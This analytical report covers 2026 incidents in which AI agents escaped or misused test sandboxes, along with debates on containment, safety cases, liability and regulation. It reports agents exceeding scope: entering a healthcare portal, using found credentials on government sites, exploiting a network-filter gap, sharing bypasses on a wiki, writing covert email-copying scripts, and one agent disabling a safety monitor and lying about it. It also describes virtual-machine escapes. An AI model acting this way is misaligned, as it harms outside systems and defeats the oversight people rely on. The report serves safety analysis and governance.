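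Both results can be correct. OpenAI simulated everyday programming, whereas AISI started from a point where a hacking agent had already failed, which is when agents in the real incidents tended to misbehave. AISI's figure also reflects both willingness and ability, because a weaker model may attempt an attack but fail to complete it. Some of the gap between Astra and Sol may therefore reflect Astra's greater skill. AISI's setting is more relevant to someone planning a hacking test, and a more skilled model puts outsiders at risk just as a more willing one does.

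AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were artificial. AISI says the model might attempt the same actions outside a simulation, but that this has not been established.

Soon after AISI published its result, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to delay a product. It also weakens any hope that each new model will be more restrained than the last.

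OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra around mid-November. It said the public version had stricter safeguards against riskier requests for hacking help, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards mainly defend against customers who want to misuse the model, and hacking tests usually run without them. They are not evidence that the model itself has become better at staying within scope.

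Restraint seems to differ measurably between models. Anthropic replayed AISI's July incident from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Mythos 5 also had the worst result in Siren, which is some evidence that Siren measures a lasting tendency, although Anthropic designed it after the incidents and may have had that model's behaviour in mind.

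### Is restraint independent of the other protections?

A newly discovered flaw in a package store does not change a model's training, so the model's restraint could still work after the flaw has broken the isolation. That would make restraint a valuable extra protection against such flaws.

Training can nevertheless link a model's restraint to its isolation. OpenAI trained its July research model while agents could reach the internet through the package store, so this weakness in the isolation may have weakened the restraint that testers needed a few weeks later. False information can also undermine both, as when Anthropic told models in a prompt that they had no internet access.

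Restraint and monitoring can also fail together. AISI found that Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would cause harm, then carried it out because it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. Its justifications never made the opposite mistake of treating a simulated target as real. A monitor that accepts the model's written reasoning can make the same error as the model.

Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses. If an impossible task leads one agent to act outside its scope, it will probably affect many others in the same way, so each agent's restraint is not an independent safeguard. Agents can also influence each other, as they did through OpenAI's message board.

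Even if runs are independent, the risk of misuse grows with their number. Suppose a sandbox has a flaw and the model misuses it in 0.6 to 1.6% of runs, the range for the newest models in Siren. In 100 runs, the chance of at least one misuse would be between 45 and 80%. Restraint at this level might protect a single run fairly well, but not the thousands of runs that a large developer carries out.

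Better average behaviour also doesn't guarantee lower risk. Anthropic notes that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often ones that nobody thought to prohibit. A model could obey all six of Siren's rules and still reach its goal in a way that none of them covers.

Testers should therefore use a model's restraint to make harm rarer, but design the isolation and monitoring as if the model had none. Anthropic takes this view in its documentation for the agents it manages. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that the documentation says model behaviour is not a security control, and warns that an agent may try another route after being blocked.

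### Testing a helpful-only model

A model's own restraint offers the least protection when testers use a helpful-only model, a version without safety training. Anthropic thinks safety training partly explains the low misuse rates of its newest models, so a version without it may have higher rates.

Written rules might still help, because a helpful-only model follows instructions and a limit on scope is an instruction. But it might just as readily follow an instruction to search everywhere or never give up. Anthropic could find out by running a helpful-only model through Siren, where the outer sandbox would contain it. Without such a result, testers should assume the model will show no restraint, and rely on isolation and live monitoring that would contain an agent willing to attack anything.

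Testers should also check whether they need a helpful-only model. The Claude models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents had their safety training and still pursued their hacking tasks for hours. If a safety-trained model attempts every exercise, removing that training will add little to the measurement and may take away what little restraint the model has.

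## Are the defences keeping pace with the models?

OpenAI began strengthening its research environments in August 2026, and its monitoring has since become much faster at detecting agents on the internet. But on 20 September an agent contacted an outside service from a training run that was supposed to be offline, and staff took more than two hours to stop it. The incident gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether containment can keep up with the models.

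### The case that containment can keep up

A company network needs outside connections for email and a website, but testers can run a hacking exercise on a few machines in a closed room with no outside connection. An agent cannot exploit a service it cannot reach, so this isolation protects outsiders from strong models as well as weak ones. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted in *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026), thinks developers should isolate tests more aggressively, even if engineers have to fly to a data centre and plug in to the network there. She also wants a manual way to cut off a model's network access. Jason Keirstead told The Stack that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Testers could use one to send software in without giving the agent a way to send anything out.

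Developers had also neglected basic measures, so they can still improve a lot by ordinary means. The cryptographer Matthew Green gives an example from July in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). When OpenAI rebuilt its package store, it did not patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Security specialists told Axios they were surprised the AI companies lacked the internal controls to detect such behaviour as it happened.

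Defenders can use the models too. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its own infrastructure. It gave them the code and configuration details, and set them goals such as reaching an outside server. The agents found ways out of virtual machines and a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression program that other widely used software relies on. The defenders' agents start with information about the environment that an agent trying to escape from a test usually has to work out, and the company can repair the flaws its agents find before the real test begins.

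### The case that it cannot

A sandbox is software, and Olson argues in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard* that it will have bugs like any other program, while the models inside it get better at finding them. Independent evidence comes from Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), he describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from the kind of virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox. The model got out three times, first through recently published flaws, then through flaws whose fixes had not yet reached him, and finally, after he had rebuilt the software from the latest code, through zero-days.

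This was one model on one machine, and Dinaburg had to restart the machine by hand when it froze, which might have exposed the agent in a monitored test. Still, the virtual machine failed to contain the agent even though he had done everything a careful administrator would do, and more.

Removing the connection would avoid this problem, but useful tests rarely run without one, because staff have to start the runs, watch them and collect the results. Even OpenAI's new offline environment keeps some links to outside networks for these purposes, according to Diario TI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, expects disconnecting whole data centres to add heavy overhead (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*). Every remaining link depends on software that may have an unknown flaw.

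People also keep making configuration mistakes, and better models do not by themselves make testers more careful. Each mistake may become more serious as models improve, because a stronger agent can find an opening that an earlier one would have missed. The number of escapes could therefore rise even if staff make the same number of mistakes every year.

Discoveries can also spread from one run to another. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI agents used a public wiki to share information, including ways around their restrictions. They first managed to write to it on 24 May, and when a moderator began deleting their text in June, backup pages appeared. A developer in this position has to fix the flaw and find every place where agents have left notes about it, including places the developer does not own.

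Anthropic says the risk grows as models improve, because they find more ways out and can do more harm once outside, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). Anthropic researcher Darya Kaviani expects models to keep finding zero-days, and Dinaburg's trial is an early sign that she may be right.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi accepts monitoring as an extra layer but not as a lasting solution for models that keep trying to get around their restrictions. If a developer only patches each attempt it catches, the underlying tendency remains and the attempts get better.

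### The case that development has to wait

Both arguments treat the pace of model development as fixed, although developers partly control it. Olson writes that OpenAI probably shouldn't be building systems with advanced hacking abilities if it can't contain them. OpenAI accepted a milder version of this view in August. It said that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead of those risks" and that it had slowed the growth of its models to meet those standards.

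On this view, containment can keep pace, but only if the developer holds back a stronger model until the environment is ready for it. A pause is useful because of the repairs made during it. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by only about 7% in two weeks, so a two-week pause without repairs would gain almost nothing. A repair that closes off a whole class of escape routes could be worth far more than the delay itself.

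Waiting is expensive, and some defences are too. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At the time, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

### The record since August

Many of the incidents that became public in the autumn had happened months earlier, so only some of them test the new protections.

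| What happened at OpenAI | When | After the August repairs? | What failed | What caught or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent entered an Australian healthcare portal | 18 June | No | The model's restraint and live monitoring | A review of old records |
| Agents misused US government websites | Summer | Probably not | The model's restraint and live monitoring | A review of old records |
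| An agent in a training run contacted a public chatbot | 20 September | Yes | A network filter, then the automatic stop | A monitoring alert, then a manual stop |
| An agent wrote scripts to copy email secretly | A few weeks before 18 November | Yes | The model's restraint, in part | The agent never ran the scripts |

The September incident is the most informative. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool, which used stored web pages, returned nothing relevant, and its first attempts to reach outside search engines failed. It then found a gap in the network filter and sent at least 20 questions to a public chatbot, including one about the capital of France (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*).

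OpenAI had based its safety case for this run on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring "would detect attempts that succeeded". In its incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the company concedes that the network access controls had a gap.

Monitoring did work in this run. It raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. In July the corresponding alert had taken eleven and a half days. But the run was supposed to stop automatically and didn't, so someone had to end it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's August rule allowed 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says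 it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and ending this run took about five times that long.

The July agents took more than a day on the internet to break into their first outside system, so a response in under three hours might have prevented that attack. The same response may be too slow to stop a quicker model.

The assumption about monitoring was also only partly true. OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same route. Its monitoring had underrated some of them, partly because it treated an agent's failure to get the information it sought as a sign that the agent had not got out. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI called the September case the first of its kind since July. That fits if it means incidents serious enough to announce, but evidently not if it means every case in which an agent got out.

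Diario TI attributes this incident to a misconfigured network service, which makes it an open path as defined here, although the agent had to look for it and news reports generally call it a breakout. A thorough check of indirect connections before the run could have found the gap. OpenAI had announced two independent layers of network control in August, but it blocked this route at two independent levels only after the incident, so the planned layers evidently did not cover it in September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, is right that the August upgrades were insufficient, but the incident doesn't show that a capable model will get through properly configured controls.

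It also complicates the argument for waiting. OpenAI had already paused some training in August to harden its environments, but the gap remained. After the September incident, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would look for the root cause or apply a quick fix and resume training.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October under tighter security, and on 23 October it announced that it was training its frontier models without access to the live internet. Most evaluations also run without live access. Agents can practise searching and browsing on stored web pages, and they can communicate only with authorised agents. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to The Vanguard USA.

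The change supports the optimists' main argument, since OpenAI removed connections instead of trusting that it could defend them all. It is also a concession to the pessimists, because OpenAI has some of the best models for finding flaws and still decided that filtering live access was not safe enough. The word "offline" calls for some caution, since the September run was also meant to be offline. The new design has more layers, but outside evaluators say they have not verified all the repairs, Diario TI reports. In one of OpenAI's trials, agents on separate virtual machines exchanged information without any network connection.

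Three later disclosures concern what models tried to do more than whether isolation held. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed on 21 October that a GPT-6 Astra agent doing internal coding work had disabled a safety monitor and lied about it, which is a failure of monitoring as well as restraint. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an internal research model that tried to reach the internet after its permitted connection had failed. This counts against the August repairs only if it happened after them and the model reached the internet.

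In the case OpenAI published on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, just after a context reset had erased its working record of the task. It never ran the scripts or sent an email, Hindustan Times reports. The incident is not evidence that a sandbox failed. OpenAI thinks the behaviour might come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but is unsure. If so, training meant to protect against one danger created another.

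Trajectory Labs' October experiments also came after OpenAI had published its lessons, a sign of how slowly good practice spreads beyond the large developers.

### Older incidents that surfaced late

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines. On 18 June it gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare portal and opened both public and private files. The Australian authorities say the agent did not reach any individual's personal data. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' activity, and informed the Australian government on 10 September. Poor monitoring explains the delay in discovering the intrusion, but not the further 30 days OpenAI took to inform the government.

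The incidents on US government websites happened in the summer, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. One agent used login details it had found online to get public data from the Census Bureau, and others posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission on a forum. Researchers at the AI security firm Transluce say another agent tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website. OpenAI was still investigating that case but said none of the incidents amounted to a breach. The data was public, so the harm was probably slight, but using somebody else's login is clearly more serious than reading a website.

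OpenAI also found at least 53 cases of an agent taking an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferring it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company accepts that this was not an appropriate use. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports that these cases predate further protections OpenAI added for training data.

These incidents are evidence of how little OpenAI could see before August. Counting them by publication date would make it look as if the new defences collapsed in the autumn. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the company has notified dozens of organisations and expects its review to take months, so more cases from the spring and summer will probably come out.

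The same delay makes it hard to interpret a period with no reported incidents. OpenAI took 54 days to find one intrusion, and Anthropic took more than six months to find its January run, so nobody can yet be confident about what happened in October or November. Faster monitoring should shorten the delay, but the September review showed that the monitoring still got some cases wrong.

Overall incident counts do not show whether defences are keeping pace either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. But that period ended before most of the repairs were made, and the number of reports also depends on how many agents are in use and how closely people watch them.

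### Is neglect or capability the main cause?

Neglect explains most of the known incidents better than model capability does. Irregular's environments had an open connection, OpenAI went back to the same package store after losing control of it, and the September run had a badly configured filter. Less capable agents misbehave in similar ways. According to Hindustan Times, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noted in December 2025 that its agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open unauthorised outside connections.

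The evidence for capability is weaker, but some of it is hard to dismiss. Dinaburg's virtual machine was up to date, and the flaws in OpenAI's package store were unknown. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the model behind the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure belonged to the Astra family, though it was not the version intended for release. It suggests, as one hypothesis, that a stronger model had found the agents' message board for the first time.

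A threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that the July incident came from a combination of capability, connections, credentials and autonomy. This is fair, but developers still need to know which of the four to work on first.

Repeating Dinaburg's trial with several generations of models would help to show whether escapes are due to neglected defences or more capable models. If a model from 2025 could escape from the outdated machine but not the updated one, and a newer model could escape from both, the difference would be due to capability. Developers could also keep a shared record of every way out that they or their agents find, noting when someone could first have known about the flaw or mistake. If most entries were old flaws and wrong settings, that would suggest developers were neglecting their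 defences, while a growing share of zero-days would suggest models were becoming more capable.

### Do sealed tests still tell testers enough?

People who favour strict isolation assume that a sealed test can measure what matters. So far, this assumption looks reasonable for hacking. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access and still found that two models could take over a defended network.

Web research is harder to seal, and a poor substitute for the internet can itself create a danger. In the September incident, the agent looked for a way out after its offline search tool had failed to return anything relevant. A sealed environment may therefore contain more tasks that an agent cannot finish legitimately, and such tasks preceded many of the earlier incidents. OpenAI's larger offline collection may reduce the problem, as would a reliable way for agents to give up.

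Comparing scores with and without live internet access would show how much sealing a test changes the score, but not which score is more accurate. For hacking, a better standard would be an attack on a real organisation that had agreed to it, with people supervising every step. If sealed-test scores predicted the results of such attacks, testers would have little reason to connect their other tests to the internet. For web research, developers could publish the share of tasks that become impossible when the agent has only stored pages, and how often agents try to leave the sealed environment during those tasks.

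### Does automated checking improve as fast as attack?

A better model improves both the search for flaws and the attacks that use them. Defenders have the plans and can begin first, but an agent can get out through a single flaw they miss. Suppose, using invented figures, that an environment has ten flaws that would each let an agent out, and an automated checker has a 90% chance of finding each, independently of the others. It will find all ten only 35% of the time. Raising the chance for each flaw to 95% would increase that to 60%. If the testers instead remove services until only two of the flaws are left, the original checker will find both 81% of the time. In this example, removing services helps more than halving the checker's failure rate.

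Attackers can also exploit a flaw after it is found, until the repair is installed. In Dinaburg's trial, some of the flaws were already public, but the repairs had not reached the software he had installed. Models could speed up the search for flaws without shortening that delay, and attackers could use the published information in the meantime. The time from discovery to a working repair in every test environment therefore matters as much as the number of flaws the checkers find.

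OpenAI's trials show that automated checking by AI agents finds serious problems, but a long list of discoveries could mean either that the agents are thorough or that the environment has many flaws. A developer could learn more by repeating the same search after each round of repairs. If the agents find fewer new flaws with the same amount of computing, the environment is probably getting safer against that model. The developer would then need to repeat the search with the next model to see whether the improvement lasts.

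Two separate teams could also estimate how many flaws remain with a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are left. If only three flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, and about 68 would be left. The method assumes the teams search independently. Two teams of agents running on the same model would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which would make the environment look safer than it is. At least one team should therefore use another developer's model.

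## Who decides whether a test is safe enough to run?

Even with a good estimate of how many flaws remain in a sandbox, someone must decide how much risk to outsiders is acceptable before starting a test. At present, the organisation that wants the results nearly always makes that decision. Neither American nor European law requires a regulator to approve a hacking test of an unreleased model, and the people whose computers are at risk usually hear of the test only if something goes wrong.

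### Policies written mainly for release

Large developers decide whether a test is safe enough to run under safety policies they wrote themselves. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the policies set conditions for halting development and deployment, and schedule evaluations during training and before and after deployment. The policies treat evaluations mainly as a way to discover danger, although in 2026 evaluations also created danger.

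OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. But a developer has to test a model to rate it, so the rating cannot determine how to contain those tests. OpenAI partly avoided this problem in August 2026 by treating Astra as possibly Critical before it had proof.

In November, OpenAI wrote that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The wording doesn't specify which decisions reach either body. A hacking test takes place within the research stage, so a review between stages might not cover it.

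Outside evaluators have a say in some tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the American and British government institutes with improving the security of the company's systems. But when an institute tests a model in its own environment, it decides how to contain the test. The British institute, AISI, did so in July, when it let its agents use the open internet and misjudged the risk, even though it had no product to sell.

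### When each side assumes the other has sealed the environment

In the tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic, either company could have checked whether the environments were connected to the internet, but neither did. Anthropic reviewed the incidents with Irregular, which was also conducting its own investigation. Irregular is responsible for supplying environments that were not isolated as intended. Anthropic is more responsible, because it removed the safeguards, told the models they had no internet access, and could have refused to start without proof that the environments were isolated.

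A contract can divide the cost between developer and supplier, but it does not bind the company whose database the agent entered. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) look to nuclear energy and other industries for examples of documentation and liability rules. The international conventions on nuclear accidents make a plant's operator liable to victims even when a supplier was at fault. A similar rule for AI tests would give victims one organisation to pursue, probably the developer that supplied the unprotected model. It could make suppliers careless, unless the developer can recover its costs from a supplier at fault.

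Anthropic's new rules require outside testers to check the configuration before every evaluation, but don't specify whether Anthropic repeats the check or who signs for the result. Misunderstandings like the one that caused the July incidents would be much less likely if a named person at the developer had seen the check succeed.

### Stopping and restarting

| What stopped in 2026 | How long | Condition for restarting | Was it met? |
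|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners | 23 July to late August | Partners commit to rules on isolation, scope and monitoring | Anthropic says so |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, ending by 18 August | Stronger environments and wider monitoring | Partly: an agent found a gap on 20 September |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI published no threshold |
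| OpenAI's work with its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs, better monitoring and a faster shutdown | OpenAI says so; outside reviewers had not verified all repairs |

Anthropic paused its internal hacking tests only briefly and restarted them while it was still correcting configuration mistakes that models had exploited. Reuters reports that the outside tests stopped for "several weeks". Under an exception in the restart rules, a partner may use the internet if it and Anthropic conclude that they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

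Anthropic set a more precise condition for an earlier pause. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before reuse. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks. Even so, some reviewers dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

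After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could resume, starting with safety research. This is sensible because an urgent project can resume without everything else resuming too. For its largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller ones, but it did not say how much, so outsiders could not judge whether it had waited long enough.

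During the September pause, agents that OpenAI had set to attack its own environment reached the live internet, and the company made repairs before it resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out a route that takes effort, or one that the monitors would detect too late.

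OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

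Neither company has said that it needed outside approval before restarting. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that developers need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they take that time voluntarily or are required to. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees they will take it, and that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last.

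### A safety case before training

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. They cover alignment, containment, monitoring, and how to run training and investigate incidents.

For containment, developers would repeatedly attack the sandbox with versions of the model saved during training, and would test every service the model could access. The Indian Express reports that they would also store agents' records so that nobody could alter them. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each be able to veto a run. Managers in charge of training would be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident.

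Giving several people a veto is better than relying on one person, but all of them would work for the company. Axios reported in August that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. However, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, so internal objections can prevail. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks carrying it out in full would be a great improvement.

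The proposal's main weakness for containment is that its guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation, so the proposal, read literally, would not have required a safety case for those runs. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues more broadly that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. However, it defines development as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards, which still leaves out testing.

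### What a case for one hacking test would have to show

Suppose a developer wants an unreleased model, running without classifiers, to make 1,000 attempts at a set of exercises in a supplier's environment. The developer's central claim is that the attempts will not harm anyone outside. Anthropic says in its sketches of safety cases that the conclusion should ideally include a limit on the probability of catastrophe. The developer might therefore claim that the chance of harming an outsider is below one in 1,000 across all the attempts. To defend that figure, it would have to support several narrower claims, most of which a 2026 incident would have disproved.

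| Claim | Evidence | Where it would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the environment can reach the internet, directly or through a service | A connection check from inside on the day, and a list of services and their links | Irregular's environments |
| The model cannot defeat the controls in the planned number of attempts | Attacks by the same model, with more attempts than the test allows | OpenAI's package store |
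| Staff or software can stop a breach before it does harm | Timed drills, including some in which the automatic stop fails | OpenAI's run of 20 September |
| No single fault disables both isolation and monitoring | Separate accounts, and trials with each protection switched off | OpenAI's environment on 19 July |
| The agent can solve each exercise or give up | A worked solution and a tested abort command | Anthropic's January run |

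The second claim is the hardest to prove, so the case should rely more on the others. If the chance of a breach during the series is 2%, the response must prevent harm in at least 95% of breaches to keep the developer within its 0.1% limit (2% × 5% = 0.1%). Showing a success rate above 95% with 95% confidence would take 59 successful drills in a row, which is a lot for a person on call but easy for an automatic stop.

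The safety case also has to specify when it stops being valid. A new version of the model or a changed network setting would require another check, and an unexplained alert would suspend the case. Under this rule, the alert of 27 June would have stopped OpenAI's run until staff could show that the containment still held. Anthropic estimates that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages, but most of the safety case for a test would describe the environment, so testers could reuse that part and add a few pages for each new exercise.

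Writing a safety case can become a formality. After a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod killed 14 people in 2006, an official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because its writers assumed the aircraft was safe. The safety case for OpenAI's training run in September also contained two assumptions that turned out to be wrong. Because OpenAI had written its assumptions down, it could at least see which ones had failed. A reviewer whose job was to disprove them might have found the gap before the agent did.

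### What the law requires before release

The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development until a system or model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as trials of a product in its intended use, which hardly describes a hacking exercise that escapes its sealed environment. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents. These evaluations must include adversarial testing, which can be hazardous, but the Act does not specify how to contain it.

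The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further by covering risks throughout a model's life. Developers who sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. It is less clear how far the code applies to a model that a developer never releases, like the one behind most of the July attack.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But most of the incidents the Act lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or at least a billion dollars in damage. Developers would probably not have to report an agent that copied a company's customer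 records. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, also emphasises release. It applies to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

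Laws against hacking apply at every stage, but legislators wrote them for people who mean to break in. The main offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require intentional access without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised, so a developer that honestly believed its test was sealed has a strong defence. That defence weakens if staff learn that agents are on other people's systems but let the test continue.

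Victims could instead sue for negligence. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and American courts often limit such claims when the loss is purely financial. Since January, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. After so many published incidents, a developer would also find it hard to claim that a breakout was unforeseeable. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a developer's policy proposals, argues that liability for severe harm would give force to other safety duties, but that the hard part is turning this principle into a workable standard.

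### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating AI developers before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. The FTC also expects to examine METR, one of the few outside evaluators that have reviewed the incidents.

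CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in mid-October the FTC subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency plans to question top executives and send demands to other companies later. The subpoenas are the latest known step, and they gather evidence but do not establish fault. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted on 1 October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

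Consumer protection law is an awkward fit for a badly contained test, because the company an agent breaks into is usually not the developer's customer. The FTC might have a better case over people whose data an agent exposed, or over misleading claims about safety. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested a more direct rule that would make developers liable for the harm if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks. Under that rule, it would not matter to the victim who had misunderstood whom.

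### The comparison with biosafety

Laboratories that handle microbes match their containment to the hazard. The American system has four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work at an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for infections that are often fatal and have no reliable treatment. Staff at this level work in an isolated part of the building, where they wear air-supplied suits or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets. The level also depends on the work, since growing a large quantity of a virus is more dangerous than examining a small sample.

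Biosafety rules also give outsiders a part in the decision, and hacking tests have no equivalent. US government guidelines for certain genetic research require an institution to have a biosafety committee that includes at least two people with no other connection to it.

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this system in 2023, but applied them mainly to guarding model weights and preventing misuse of released models. Tests could have a similar scale. A weak model might need only a network that blocks traffic by default, while the strongest would have to be tested with no outside connection and with someone on duty who can stop the run.

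The comparison fails in some important respects. Biologists usually choose a containment level from a record of past infections, but a new model has no record, and the test is supposed to provide one. Their practice of handling unidentified samples with extra caution would still transfer well. A model may also look for weaknesses in its sandbox, which a microbe cannot do. A sealed cabinet that holds a virus this year will still hold it next year, but a sandbox may not hold the next model, or even the same model with better tools and more agents.

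Biosafety levels also do not determine who maintains a shared barrier. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a high-containment site at Pirbright in England, most likely through leaking drains. A research institute and a vaccine company shared the site, and uncertainty over who should pay for repairs had helped delay them.

### The cost of waiting

A developer that skips a hacking test may release a model without knowing what it can attack or how strong its safeguards need to be. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in its incidents. The company has since added a test in which the exercise is misconfigured and has no permitted solution. This test is dangerous if it has any connection to the outside, but without it the company might again miss such misbehaviour.

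Postponing a test does much less harm than skipping it, as long as the developer also holds back the model. An unmeasured ability poses little danger while nobody uses the model, so most of the harm is delay. This doesn't apply to a model that employees already use with real tools, or to one whose weights are public. The danger then exists whether or not anyone tests for it, which could justify a small test under imperfect containment.

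A developer that decides alone has a reason to start a test too early, even if its staff are careful, because a delay mainly hurts the developer while most of the harm from a breach falls on outsiders. Liability would make the developer pay for some of that harm afterwards, but a reviewer with the power to refuse a test could prevent the breach.

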